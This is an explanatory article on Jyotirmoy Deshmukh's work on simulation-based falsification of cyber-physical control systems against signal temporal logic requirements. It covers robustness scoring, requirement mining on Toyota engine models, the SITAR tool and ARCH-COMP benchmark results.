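# Jyotirmoy Deshmukh's work on falsifying cyber-physical systems against temporal logic requirements

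## How a search for requirement violations works

Falsification is a way of testing control systems by automated search. An engineer states in a formal language what a system must always or never do. A program then simulates the system repeatedly with different inputs, searching for a run that breaks the requirement. Falsification is usually applied to cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls a physical process, such as an engine with its controller or an insulin pump that sets its dose from a glucose sensor.

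Jyotirmoy Deshmukh has worked on the method in industry and then at a university. He received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2010, held a fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania, and then spent five years at Toyota's North American research and development arm, according to the biographies for his talks *How Formal Specifications Can Be a Game Changer* (2023) and *Safe Autonomy through Neuro-symbolic AI and Statistical Reasoning* (2025). He is now an associate professor of computer science at the University of Southern California. He moved there in August 2017, according to ScholarLink's *Dr. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh*, a third-party directory entry.

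### Why engineers simulate instead of proving

Carmakers design most controllers on a computer before any hardware exists. One model, called the plant, describes the physical process with differential and algebraic equations, and another describes the control software. Together they form a closed-loop model, in which the controller and the plant react to each other. The closed-loop model still takes inputs from outside, such as the driver pressing the pedal. The industry's standard tool for building and running such models is Simulink, a block-diagram language from MathWorks.

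In *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues write that designers traditionally check a design by choosing some test inputs from experience, simulating them and inspecting the resulting curves by eye. A proof that no input can make the system violate a requirement would be better, but no general procedure can produce one for the hybrid systems they study.

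Cyber-physical systems are hard to analyze because they mix continuous change with discrete switching, which makes them "hybrid". In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan give the example of a house heater that switches on when the room is five degrees below the target and off when it is five degrees above. Between switches, the temperature follows a differential equation. The simplest safety question about such a system is reachability, which asks whether the system can get from a given starting state to a dangerous one, such as a room at 10 degrees. For hybrid systems in general, this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

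The problem is undecidable even for some simple systems. An algorithm can solve it if every continuous variable is a clock ticking at the same constant rate and the switching rules only compare clocks with fixed numbers and reset them. If even one clock can pause in some modes, the problem becomes undecidable. It is also undecidable for systems with three variables that move at a constant velocity within each region of space and change velocity at the borders, although the two-variable case is decidable. An engine model with nonlinear equations and large lookup tables is much more complex than either of these undecidable systems.

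Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but a particular system may still be proved safe. Many verification tools compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If that set contains no dangerous states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them. These tools also have trouble with large systems. In *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues, including Deshmukh (2015), report that in their experience sound verification tools do not scale to the complex control systems they study. In a 2014 talk, *Making Formal Methods Work in Industrial Practice*, Deshmukh asked what could be formally established using only simulation. Falsification is a modest answer, since a simulation can show that a system violates a requirement.

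### Stating the requirement

Engineers often start with requirements that are too vague to refute. Jin and colleagues encountered examples in the car industry such as "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle". To write a requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a language first proposed for analog and mixed-signal circuits, an engineer must specify numbers and times.

Its smallest pieces are predicates, inequalities about signals at one moment, such as speed ≤ 120. "Not" and "and" combine them in the ordinary way, and three operators add time:

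- always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120) holds if the speed stays at or below 120 throughout the first 20 seconds.
- eventually[0,20] (speed ≥ 100) holds if the speed reaches 100 at some moment in those 20 seconds.
- (throttle ≤ 5) until[2,4] (speed ≤ 30) holds if the speed is at or below 30 at some moment between seconds 2 and 4, and the throttle stays at or below 5 up to that moment.

STL's temporal operators can be nested, so an engineer can require that after every disturbance the pressure return to its target within a set time and stay there. STL cannot quantify over its own constants, so it cannot express the textbook definition of stability ("for every ε there is a δ").

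A plain true-or-false verdict is a poor guide for a search. A thousand passing runs all look alike, although some may have come within a hair of failing. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas dealt with this for metric temporal logic, a relative of STL, by measuring how robustly a run satisfies a formula; Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler did the same for STL. The resulting number is the robustness of the run, written ρ. Any predicate can take the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for the signals, and the rules build up from there:

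| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)), the margin at that moment |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | the infimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the supremum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same interval |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | the supremum, over t′ in that interval, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the infimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to t′ |

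The infimum is the lowest value, or the limit that the values approach from above, and the supremum is the highest value, or the limit that they approach from below. So an "always" requirement is scored at the run's worst moment and an "eventually" requirement at its best. The robustness of the whole run is the value at time 0. A positive value means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the run violates it. A value of zero is inconclusive, because the formula and its negation then both score zero.

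### A worked example, and a problem of units

Jin and colleagues illustrate the rules with a Simulink model of a car with a four-speed automatic transmission. It is a teaching model and not an industrial one. Its inputs are the throttle position and the brake torque; the outputs of interest are the vehicle's speed in miles per hour, the engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear. The requirement is that the speed never exceeds 120 and the engine speed never exceeds 4500:

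always (speed ≤ 120) and always (rpm ≤ 4500)

The predicates have margins 120 − speed and 4500 − rpm. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the run, which occurs where the signal peaks, and "and" takes the smaller of the two results. So two peaks are enough to compute the robustness. Here are two invented runs:

| Invented run | Peak speed | Peak rpm | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 4400 | min(10, 100) = 10 |
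| B | 118 | 4600 | min(2, −100) = −100 |

Run A satisfies the requirement and run B violates it, but their robustness values are distorted because they come from comparing miles per hour with revolutions per minute. In run B, the −100 comes entirely from the engine speed. If the car had also reached 130 mph, a second violation, the robustness would still be min(−10, −100) = −100, because the larger numbers for engine speed mask the violation in vehicle speed.

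When a run stays within both limits, the speed margin masks the engine margin instead, which can misdirect the search. In run A, the engine is about 2 percent below its limit and the car about 8 percent below its own, so the engine is proportionally closer to a violation. Yet the robustness is the speed margin, 10. Raising the peak engine speed from 4400 to 4480 cuts the engine margin from 100 to 20, most of the way to a violation, but the robustness is min(10, 20), still 10, so the value guiding the search doesn't reflect that progress.

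Breach, the toolbox that Jin and colleagues use, can weight each predicate to even out such differences, though someone has to choose the weights. Dividing each margin by its limit gives run A a score of min(0.083, 0.022) = 0.022. This score comes from the engine margin, so any rise in engine speed now lowers it. Positive weights never change the sign of a score, so they don't affect which runs are violations, only how the search reaches them.

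### The loop

Because every run has a robustness value ρ, a tool can search for a bug by minimizing ρ over all permitted inputs and stopping once ρ is negative. An input signal has a value at every instant, so the search would have infinitely many quantities to choose. Falsification tools avoid this by letting the search set the input only at a short list of times, called control points, and using a fixed rule to fill in the values between them. The rule may hold the last value, draw a straight line to the next one, or fit a smooth curve.

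Suppose a run of the transmission model lasts 30 seconds and the throttle may change at 0, 10 and 20 seconds, holding its value in between. The whole throttle signal is then three numbers between 0 and 100. The loop goes as follows:

1. The engineer fixes the control points, the permitted range of each value and the rule for filling in the signal.
2. The tool picks a first set of values, often at random, and builds the input signal from them.
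3. The simulator runs the closed-loop model on that input and records the outputs.
4. The tool computes the robustness of the recorded run.
5. If the robustness is negative, the tool returns the input as a counterexample and stops. If not, an optimizer uses the robustness values so far to propose new values, and the loop returns to step 3 until the budget of simulations runs out.

Choosing too many control points in the first step makes the search space too large for the optimizer to search well. But Deshmukh and colleagues warn that if there are too few, the tool may be unable to produce the input shape that triggers the bug. For example, if a fault appears only when the driver presses the pedal twice within five seconds, a throttle input that changes every ten seconds will never expose it.

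Jin and colleagues' experiments on the transmission model give some idea of how many simulations a search needs. They were mining requirements, which means using repeated falsification to find the tightest limits that the model satisfies. The correct limits, 155.5 mph for top speed and 4857 rpm for engine speed, were easy to check because full throttle produces them. The procedure took 120 simulations to find them with one number describing the input, and 513 with two. In a more thorough search with ten random starts instead of one, going from two numbers to four raised the count from 1,482 to 2,362. All four set-ups found the correct limits, so using more numbers to describe the input did not improve the result on this easy problem.

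### Choosing the next input

The tools differ most in step 5. The optimizer cannot calculate a slope from the model's equations, because the tool treats the model as a black box. The minimum and maximum operations in the robustness rules also put kinks in the function. The function can have many local minima, and no solver is guaranteed to find the lowest.

In the 2015 paper, Breach, which Donzé built, combines random sampling with local search. It draws starting points uniformly from the space of input values and runs the Nelder–Mead method from each. Nelder–Mead, which needs no derivatives, keeps a small cluster of points, one more than there are numbers to choose (a triangle when there are two). It repeatedly replaces the point with the highest robustness, typically with one on the far side of the others, so that the cluster moves toward lower robustness and contracts around a low spot.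 Breach returns the lowest robustness found from all the starts. The user chooses the number of starts, and for a given amount of computation, using more of them covers more of the space but leaves less time for each local search.

*S-TaLiRo*, by Yashwanth Annapureddy, Che Liu, Georgios Fainekos and Sriram Sankaranarayanan, presents their Matlab toolbox of the same name, which searches for the runs of lowest robustness. The toolbox uses global heuristics, which are designed to avoid settling in the first local minimum they reach. Simulated annealing changes the current input at random and accepts every improvement. It also accepts some changes for the worse, less often as the search goes on, so it can escape a shallow local minimum early in the search. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of inputs from a probability distribution, keeps the best and shifts the distribution towards them.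 The toolbox also offers ant-colony optimization, in which good solutions raise the chance of sampling similar ones. Robustness does seem to be a useful guide. In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) found that their robustness-guided search falsified requirements on complex models more consistently than uniform random sampling.

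The 2015 paper leaves open which of the two approaches is better, because comparing them was outside its scope. One reason for wanting a search module in Breach was to have more freedom in describing inputs. For instance, an engineer can let the search choose the height and timing of a step in the input, instead of values at fixed times.

Deshmukh co-authored, with Xiaoqing Jin, Donzé and Sanjit Seshia, the work that extended Breach to Simulink models and to the falsification of STL formulas, though he created neither tool. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013), the conference version of the 2015 paper, lists that extension among its contributions and names S-TaLiRo as a possible engine for the search. With Jin, James Kapinski and Maler, Deshmukh later adapted another optimizer, Tabu search, which avoids repeating inputs by keeping a list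 of those already tried.

### What a failed search leaves open

A counterexample settles the matter for the model. Anyone can feed the same input to the same simulation and watch the requirement fail, and it makes no difference how clever or how lucky the search was. (Whether the real car would do the same depends on how faithful the model is.)

A search may end without a counterexample because none exists, because the optimizer missed one, or because the control points excluded it. The pseudocode in the 2015 paper does not distinguish these cases. If the minimum it computes is not negative, it reports that the model satisfies the requirement, which would follow only if the optimizer had found the true minimum over all inputs. Jin and colleagues concede in their text that the tool may miss a counterexample that exists. They argue that a requirement that survives extensive simulation is still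 useful because it is probably close to the true one.

The accuracy of a mined requirement depends on how thorough the search is, as results on gear changes from Deshmukh and his colleagues show. They mined the shortest time that a transmission model stays in second gear after shifting into it. Their procedure proposes a minimum stay, searches for a run with a shorter one, lowers the proposal whenever it finds one, and stops when it finds none. It stopped at 1.05 seconds with 5 random starts, 0.14 seconds with 100, and 0.06 seconds with 1,000. Because the gear is a whole number, the robustness is flat over large regions of the input space and gives a local search no direction to follow, so only more starting points helped. The search with 5 starts had found no violation of "at least 1.05 seconds in second gear", although the model can leave that gear after 0.06 seconds, about one-eighteenth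 of the required time.

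## Searching Toyota's engine models for violations

Falsification needs a requirement to violate, but engineers who inherit old controller code often have none. The code has usually changed over years, and few people besides its original developers understand it well. Requirement mining, which Xiaoqing Jin, Donzé, Deshmukh and Sanjit Seshia published in 2013 and extended in 2015, extracts a requirement from the model. Deshmukh was at Toyota's technical center, Donzé and Seshia were at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jin moved from the University of California, Riverside to Toyota between the two papers.

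### Mining a requirement

The engineer supplies a template, which is an STL formula with some of its numbers left blank. In always[0,τ] (speed < π), for example, the blanks are the time τ and the speed π. Jin and colleagues fill them in with a loop:

1. Simulate the model on one or more ordinary inputs and keep the recorded runs.
2. Find the tightest values for the blanks that all the recorded runs satisfy.
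3. Try to falsify the resulting requirement.
4. If the search finds a counterexample, add its run to the collection and return to step 2. If not, stop and report the requirement.

Suppose the template is "the speed never exceeds π" and the first run peaks at 90 mph. The loop sets π just above 90, the search finds a run that reaches 130, the loop raises π to just above 130, and so on until the search can't find a run that exceeds π.

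Step 2 asks for the tightest values because a loose limit, such as 500 mph, fits every run by a large margin but is no use to the engineer. Jin and colleagues therefore look for values that fit every run but would fail on at least one if changed by no more than a chosen tolerance. Finding such values is fast when the template is monotonic, meaning that moving a number in one direction never makes the formula harder to satisfy. For example, a car that never exceeds 100 mph never exceeds 101 either, so the program can repeatedly halve the range of possible limits. No algorithm can decide whether every template is monotonic, but Z3, an automated solver for logical formulas, was able to decide it for all the transmission templates.

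When a template has two blanks, tightening one usually loosens the other, so the engineer must choose which to prioritize. One template for the transmission model was that the car cannot reach 100 mph within τ seconds while its engine speed stays below π. With time prioritized, the loop's result was that the car cannot do this in less than 12.2 seconds. The tolerance was 0.1 seconds, so some recorded run did it in 12.3 seconds.

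### A bug in a diesel engine controller

In the industrial test, an experimental controller for a diesel engine's airpath regulated the pressure in the intake manifold. The closed-loop model had more than 4,000 Simulink blocks, including lookup tables, switches and arbitrary Matlab functions. Its inputs were a constant engine speed and a fuel injection rate that jumped from one value to another at a set time. Jin and colleagues used S-TaLiRo for the falsification step.

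They began with overshoot, the highest value the pressure signal reaches after the jump in fuel. S-TaLiRo found simulations that exceeded each of the first seven proposed limits in turn, but none that exceeded the eighth. The whole procedure took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

Next they mined the settling time, with the template always[τ,∞) (|x| < π), where x is the difference between the pressure and its reference value. The designers cared most about fast settling and would accept an error of up to 10 percent of the signal's amplitude, so the loop minimized τ first. After four rounds, τ was almost at the end of the simulation and the error was still too large, because S-TaLiRo had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating and never settled. The designers had not expected this and confirmed that it was a real bug. The cause was one wrong value in a lookup table, which stored precomputed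 approximations of the control law to save computing time.

Nobody had set the tool to look for oscillations. Jin and colleagues argue that this is the advantage of finding bugs by mining, because a direct search would need a formula for the oscillation, and the engineer doesn't know its amplitude, frequency or start time. The argument has some merit, but the designers' 10 percent tolerance would have been enough to write an ordinary settling requirement with a guessed deadline. Jin and colleagues don't compare mining with a direct search of that kind, so the case shows that mining can find a serious bug in an industrial model, but not whether plain falsification would have missed it.

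The designers corrected the fault and removed some blocks to make the control code faster, which left about 3,000 blocks. Mining the new version took five rounds and about 4 hours for overshoot, and 18 rounds and about 9 hours for settling time. The slowest settling the search found no longer showed the oscillation. Each procedure stopped after a final search of 2,000 simulations found no violation, which is good evidence that the repair worked but not proof.

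### Why gears defeat a local search

The minimum time in second gear that Jin and colleagues mined kept shrinking as they added random starts, because the robustness was too flat to guide the Nelder–Mead search. The predicate "gear = 2" scores 0 in second gear and −1 in first, with no values in between, so a slightly different throttle input usually leaves the robustness unchanged.

The simulation counts support this. The run with 1,000 starts used 1,246 simulations, and at least 1,000 of those must have been of the starting points. In effect the tool was sampling at random, and it did better with more starts because it had more samples.

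The shortest stay, about 0.06 seconds, came from a quick upshift through first, second and third gear, which would jolt the passengers. Jin and colleagues also looked for short detours from first gear to second and back, or from third to second and back, which would definitely be faults. They report that neither is possible, but they base this conclusion on the same kind of search.

### SITAR: searching on a grid

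Flat robustness is common in industrial models because their controllers switch between operating modes on combinations of yes-or-no conditions. Robustness stays constant across wide regions of the input space and drops only in a few narrow ones. Deshmukh, Jin, James Kapinski and Oded Maler designed SITAR (for "stochastic Tabu search and refinement") for such models. Maler worked at Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, and the other three at Toyota.

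SITAR restricts the search to a grid. Each input may take only certain values, and only at certain control points. If the throttle can be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 at three control points, then (50, 25, 100) is one input on the grid. Its neighbours are the inputs that differ from it by one step in one place, such as (50, 50, 100). As Deshmukh and colleagues describe it, the search then works like this:

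1. Simulate the current input and put it on the Tabu list, a record of the inputs already tried.
2. Pick neighbours at random that are not on the list, up to a number that the user sets. Simulate each and add it to the list.
3. Move to the neighbour with the lowest robustness. Now and then, with a small probability, accept a worse one.
4. If no neighbour is better, if progress is slow or if the permitted number of moves runs out, restart from a random input that is not on the list.
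5. When the restarts run out, make the grid finer and begin again.

The tool stops as soon as it finds a negative robustness value. It samples neighbours instead of trying them all because each one requires a simulation and there can be many. A model with nine inputs and three control points for each has 27 values to choose, and each value can go up or down, so a candidate input can have 54 neighbours.

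Refinement is for engineers who don't know how many control points they need. The crudest method halves all the steps in value and time, but the grid then grows very quickly. SITAR can instead add a single value, or a single control point in the middle of the largest gap. With control points at 0, 1.1, 5.3, 7.3 and 10 seconds, the new point goes at 3.2, midway between 1.1 and 5.3.

### How it compared with S-TaLiRo

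Deshmukh and colleagues ran SITAR and S-TaLiRo on four models. Both tools falsified every requirement on two of them, an air-fuel controller and a prototype powertrain air controller from an early design phase at Toyota. Each requirement was that a signal stay below a threshold, so a higher threshold is harder to violate. Toyota kept the air controller's thresholds secret.

| Model and threshold | SITAR | S-TaLiRo |
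|---|---|---|
| Air-fuel, 0.024 | 23 s, 18 simulations | 13 s, 5 simulations |
| Air-fuel, 0.028 | 3 s, 2 simulations | 19 s, 7 simulations |
| Air-fuel, 0.032 | 102 s, 71 simulations | 79 s, 32 simulations |
| Powertrain air, lowest | 3,996 s, 18 simulations | 2,448 s, 6 simulations |
| Powertrain air, middle | 8,424 s, 31 simulations | 21,348 s, 51 simulations |
| Powertrain air, highest | 8,784 s, 39 simulations | 26,568 s, 71 simulations |

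In the air-fuel tests, SITAR needed 18 simulations at a threshold of 0.024 and only 2 at 0.028. A signal that reaches 0.028 has also passed 0.024, so the input found on the second try would have violated the 0.024 requirement too. Deshmukh and colleagues give one figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The powertrain air model is the more important test because it is the industrial one and is slow to run, taking almost five seconds to simulate one second of engine operation. SITAR was slower than S-TaLiRo at the lowest threshold but took less than half the time at the other two. Its advantage is smaller when measured by the number of simulations: it needed 39 percent fewer at the middle threshold and 45 percent fewer at the highest, which is encouraging but not conclusive. At the middle threshold, S-TaLiRo also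 took about 420 seconds per simulation and SITAR about 270, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

### The mode-selection model and a question of fairness

SITAR's most striking success came on a small artificial model. Eight inputs, each between 0 and 100, select an operating mode, and the output depends on that mode and a ninth input between −5 and 5. To violate the requirement, four of the eight inputs must be above 90 while the other four are below 10. A tool that draws the eight values at random has a one in ten chance of getting each one right, so its chance of getting all eight right is 10⁻⁸.

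Using simulated annealing, S-TaLiRo found no violation in 3,000 simulations. SITAR found one after 233 simulations. It searched a hand-chosen grid in which each of the eight inputs could be 0, 10, 90 or 100.

One could object that the grid reveals too much of the answer. Only 100 is above 90 on the grid and only 0 is below 10, so each input has a one in four chance of being right. The chance of a random hit rises to (1/4)⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 1,500 times higher than before. The values 10 and 90 are also the exact thresholds at which the model switches modes. Deshmukh and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that such values describe the range of the inputs and typical operating conditions, and that design engineers can supply them fairly easily.

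They also ran SITAR on an evenly spaced grid, where it took 2,058 simulations. This only partly answers the charge of hand-picking. In slides for the conference talk, Deshmukh and colleagues list 35 input values for both grids, which fits four values for each of eight inputs and three for the ninth. Four evenly spaced values from 0 to 100 include both ends, so a random draw from this grid has the same (1/4)⁸ chance. Any grid this coarse helps when the solution lies at the extremes, because eight inputs can be set to 0 or 100 in only 256 ways, one of which selects the faulty mode.

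The grid can't fully explain the result, however. Even if each of the three control points in a run counted as a separate random draw, 233 simulations would have about a 1 percent chance of a hit and 2,058 about a 9 percent chance. The local search probably helped. A fairer comparison would have given S-TaLiRo the same few values to choose from, and without one it is hard to say how much the Tabu search contributed.

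### When the control points are the problem

The rate-detection model tests refinement. Its output drops below the permitted level only if the input signal falls at a rate between 2.2 and 3.2 during a window from 5 to 7 seconds. A search needs control points near that window to produce such a signal, so S-TaLiRo failed with two control points and with four, after 2,000 simulations each time. With eight, it found a violation in 17 simulations and one second.

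SITAR started with two, three or four control points and added more as it went. It succeeded every time, in 206 to 575 simulations. In the plotted refinement history, the search got stuck from the fourth refinement to the seventh and broke through at the eighth. So S-TaLiRo is much better here if an engineer already knows the right number of control points, but SITAR is better if the engineer would otherwise start at two and double after each failure, which would take 4,017 simulations at this experiment's budgets.

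### What the convergence theorem promises

Deshmukh and colleagues call an input a robust violation if it breaks the requirement and still does so after any small enough change to its values or their timing. They prove that if the model has such an input and the refinement scheme is suitable, the probability that SITAR finds a violation tends to 1 as the permitted numbers of moves, restarts and refinements all grow without limit.

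They sketch the proof for the scheme that halves every step. A robust violation has a small region of violating inputs around it, and a fine enough grid must have a point in that region. Because each grid contains finitely many inputs and the Tabu list stops the search from repeating itself, the chance of never reaching that point shrinks to zero.

This argument does not rely on robustness to guide the search, so it would also hold for a search that moved over the grid at random. It gives no estimate of how long finding a violation will take. The grid for the mode-selection model, with 27 values to choose, already contains about 7.6 × 10¹⁵ different inputs. The theorem does not cover violations that occur only at isolated input values, and an engineer cannot use it to conclude anything from a search that stops after 3,000 simulations without finding a violation.

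### Learning from every simulation

Bayesian optimization uses the scores of all the inputs tried so far, whereas SITAR records which inputs it has tried but makes little use of their scores once it has moved on. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates an input that looks either promising or informative. The extra computation is worthwhile when each simulation takes minutes. Deshmukh, Horvat and colleagues (2017) applied this method to falsification in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems through Bayesian Optimization*. Gaussian processes work poorly with many variables, so they searched a space with fewer dimensions and used a random linear map to turn each point into a full input. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, a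 study led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2025) credit the 2017 paper with showing that the approach is comparable to other optimizers. They object that it used a different map for each example, with no clear advice on which to choose, and that the field has since replaced its benchmark problems.

Their own remedy is to keep all the variables and fit the statistical model only within a box around the best input so far. The box grows when the search improves and shrinks when it stalls. They gave each method 20 attempts of up to 1,000 simulations. On three transmission requirements with 40 numbers to choose, plain Bayesian optimization never succeeded, while the version with a box succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of attempts. A simpler method that searches along random lines, without a statistical model, succeeded every time and needed fewer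 simulations on average. But on a small artificial problem whose violations lie in a corner of the input space, plain Bayesian optimization beat the version with a box. A requirement that forbids a particular sequence of gears over 15 seconds was still difficult to violate. Its robustness is flat for the same reason as in the 2015 mining experiments. The version with a box violated it in 25 to 45 percent of attempts, depending on the rule for choosing the next input, while a method that alternates between extreme values and random ones succeeded in 30 percent.

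## The Toyota powertrain benchmark and the ARCH-COMP competition

Toyota kept key figures from its engine models secret, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments on them. In 2014, Jin and Deshmukh, with James Kapinski, Koichi Ueda and Ken Butts, published *Powertrain control verification benchmark*, which offered researchers a public alternative, a set of engine-control models with requirements in STL. The benchmark soon entered ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify or test hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017) gave preliminary results on the Toyota model when the falsification category began. The benchmark was still in the competition in 2026, under the name AFC.

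Deshmukh contributed as a benchmark author. Besides the 2014 paper, he co-wrote two papers for the ARCH workshop, which hosts the competition. He wrote one in 2014 with the same four colleagues and was first author of the other in 2015. He is not listed as an author on any falsification report from 2017 to 2026, so the tools and results below are other people's work.

### The engine model

The controller has to keep the ratio of air to fuel near a target, because the ratio affects emissions, fuel efficiency and torque. In normal driving the target is 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel. When the driver moves the throttle, the air flow changes at once and the controller has to adjust the fuel to match. It sets the fuel from an estimate of how much air is entering the cylinders (feedforward control) and corrects it using the ratio measured in the exhaust (feedback control). The exhaust takes time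 to reach the sensor, so the correction always comes late, and a sharp throttle movement causes a brief error.

The model has four operating modes: startup, normal, power and sensor failure. Power mode applies at wide throttle angles, where the controller targets a richer air-fuel ratio of 12.5 and uses only feedforward control.

*Progress on Powertrain Verification Challenge with C2E2* (Fan, Duggirala and colleagues, 2015) describes the benchmark's three versions. Model 1 is the most complex, with lookup tables, delays and switches. Model 2 has nonlinear equations and a controller that updates some of its values at fixed intervals. Model 3 has only polynomial equations and a controller that acts continuously, which makes it the easiest for proof tools.

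### Three requirements

The competition uses three requirements, which all limit μ, the error in the air-fuel ratio as a fraction of its target. For example, μ = 0.01 means the ratio is 1 percent too high. The throttle angle is θ, in degrees.

- **AFC27** concerns recovery from a sharp throttle change in normal mode (0 ≤ θ < 61.2). From 1 to 5 seconds after the change, the error must stay below 0.8 percent: always[11,50] ((rise or fall) → always[1,5] (|μ| < 0.008)). A "rise" means that the angle is below 8.8 and exceeds 40 within 0.05 seconds, and a "fall" is the reverse.
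- **AFC29** limits the error at all times in normal mode, after the first 11 seconds: always[11,50] (|μ| < 0.007).
- **AFC33** is the same formula in power mode (61.2 ≤ θ ≤ 81.2).

The numbers 27, 29 and 33 are the formula numbers from the 2014 paper, according to *Falsification Problems*, a problem sheet from Arizona State University's CPS Lab. The lab slightly modified the model to make falsification easier, but did not specify the change. It also widened the search by letting the height and period of the throttle pulses vary during a run.

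Earlier results gave good reason to expect violations in normal mode. Jin and colleagues applied requirement mining to that mode in 2015, and the worst errors they found were 0.00976 with the ratio below its target and 0.00878 with the ratio above it. Both exceed the limit of 0.007 in AFC29.

The mined settling times suggest that AFC27 is closer to the boundary between being satisfied and being violated. After throttle pulses, the error settled to within 0.0075 in 1.244 seconds. If that also held for the competition's model, AFC27 could be violated only in the first quarter of a second of its four-second window. The comparison is rough, because the model versions and input ranges may differ. SITAR's air-fuel tests, for instance, violated a threshold as high as 0.032.

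### What researchers have proved about it

Many proof tools accept only systems whose equations are linear, at least within each region of the state space. Deshmukh, Ito and colleagues (2015), in *Piecewise-Affine Approximations for a Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, tried to turn the engine model into such a system. They started from a simplified version with constant inputs and compared two methods supplied by the software company Maplesoft. The first divides the whole state space into simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalent of triangles. With 1,968 simplices, the average error in the air-fuel ratio was still 0.96, about 6.5 percent of the target and far too large to check a limit of 0.7 percent. The second approximates each part of each equation separately. It reduced the error to 0.04, but its parts can combine into as many as 1.8 × 10¹⁵ regions, though many of these are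 empty. The paper left translating the result for a proof tool to future work.

The same year, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues at the University of Illinois published a proof for Model 3 in *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*. Their tool, C2E2, simulates the system from one starting state and widens the result into a tube that is certain to contain every run from nearby states. If the tube stays within the permitted limits, all those runs are safe. If only part of the tube crosses a limit, the tool splits the starting region into smaller pieces and repeats the check. With about 50 simulations and ten minutes of computing, C2E2 proved that in normal mode the ratio stays within 2 percent of its target from one second after a throttle rise. It also refuted some stricter requirements, such as staying within 2 percent during startup.

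The proof covers only two chosen sets of driver behaviour, and C2E2 could not handle the delays and lookup tables of Model 1. It also could not verify Model 2, because the tubes became too wide when the controller updated at intervals. The proof does not conflict with counterexamples to AFC27, because it applies to Model 3, which is a simpler system, and uses a limit of 2 percent, which is much looser than AFC27's 0.8 percent.

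Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017) obtained a weaker, statistical result for Model 1 in *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*. They generated C++ code from the Simulink model and ran it with randomly chosen engine speeds and input profiles. They concluded that the desired properties hold for at least 98 percent of the possible initial operating conditions. In a poster of the same title, they put the probability that this conclusion is wrong at no more than 0.001. Such a result takes few runs when violations are rare. If every run passes, 342 random runs are enough, because 0.98³⁴² is just under 0.001. But the result still allows violations in up to 2 percent of cases, which falsification is meant to find.

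### The rules in 2026

Eight tools took part in 2026, according to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). Each team runs its own tool on its own computers and tries to falsify each requirement ten times, since most of the tools involve chance. Each trial may use at most 1,500 simulations. The main figures are the number of successful trials and the average number of simulations in those trials. Failed trials don't count towards the average, so a tool that fails often can still have a low average.

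The teams also submit the inputs they found. Since 2021, the organisers have independently checked that each input is within the permitted range and violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness is consistent with the verdict. They stress that they have seen no sign of cheating and that the check is meant to catch mistakes.

The organisers fix the form of the AFC input and switch off sensor faults. The throttle takes ten values, each held for five seconds, and the engine speed is a single constant between 900 and 1,100 rpm, so a tool has eleven numbers to choose.

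### Results on the engine model

Six of the eight tools have AFC results, and the organisers add random testing for comparison. Four of the six build on ideas from earlier sections:

- ARIsTEO runs S-TaLiRo on a fast approximation of the model and checks the results on the model itself.
- ATheNA mixes robustness with a score that its developers write by hand.
- Ψ-TaLiRo uses a form of Bayesian optimization.
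- ForeSee deals with the problem of mixed units by computing robustness for only some parts of the formula and a plain true or false for the rest.

FlexiFal fits a decision tree to simulated runs and uses it to predict which inputs will cause a violation. GLLMPro, a new entrant from Åbo Akademi University in Finland, prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 for inputs.

| 2026 entry | AFC27: successful trials, average simulations | AFC29: successful trials, average simulations |
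|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 25.1 |
| ARIsTEO | 10 of 10, 5.9 | 10 of 10, 3.5 |
| ATheNA | 9 of 10, 242.2 | 10 of 10, 16.4 |
| FlexiFal | 10 of 10 (8 confirmed), 32.6 | 10 of 10, 200 |
| ForeSee | 10 of 10, 2.5 | 10 of 10, 1 |
| GLLMPro | 10 of 10, 1.3 | 10 of 10, 1.1 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 of 10, 101.8 | 10 of 10, 9.1 |

AFC29 is easy to falsify, since even random testing succeeds every time. For AFC27, random testing failed in all ten trials, finding no violation in 15,000 inputs. By the statistical check, that would support the claim that at least 99.95 percent of inputs satisfy AFC27. Strangely, ForeSee typically found a violation on its second or third simulation, when it had almost no robustness values to learn from.

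If the ten throttle values are drawn uniformly, nearly half of all random inputs contain a rise or fall after the eleventh second, so the throttle jump is easy to produce. The difficulty more likely arises because the violations lie at the edges of the permitted range. Some of ARIsTEO's counterexamples had throttle values so close to the 61.2-degree limit that they rounded to it. A uniform random draw seldom lands that close to an edge, but a tool that tries extreme values early will reach one quickly.

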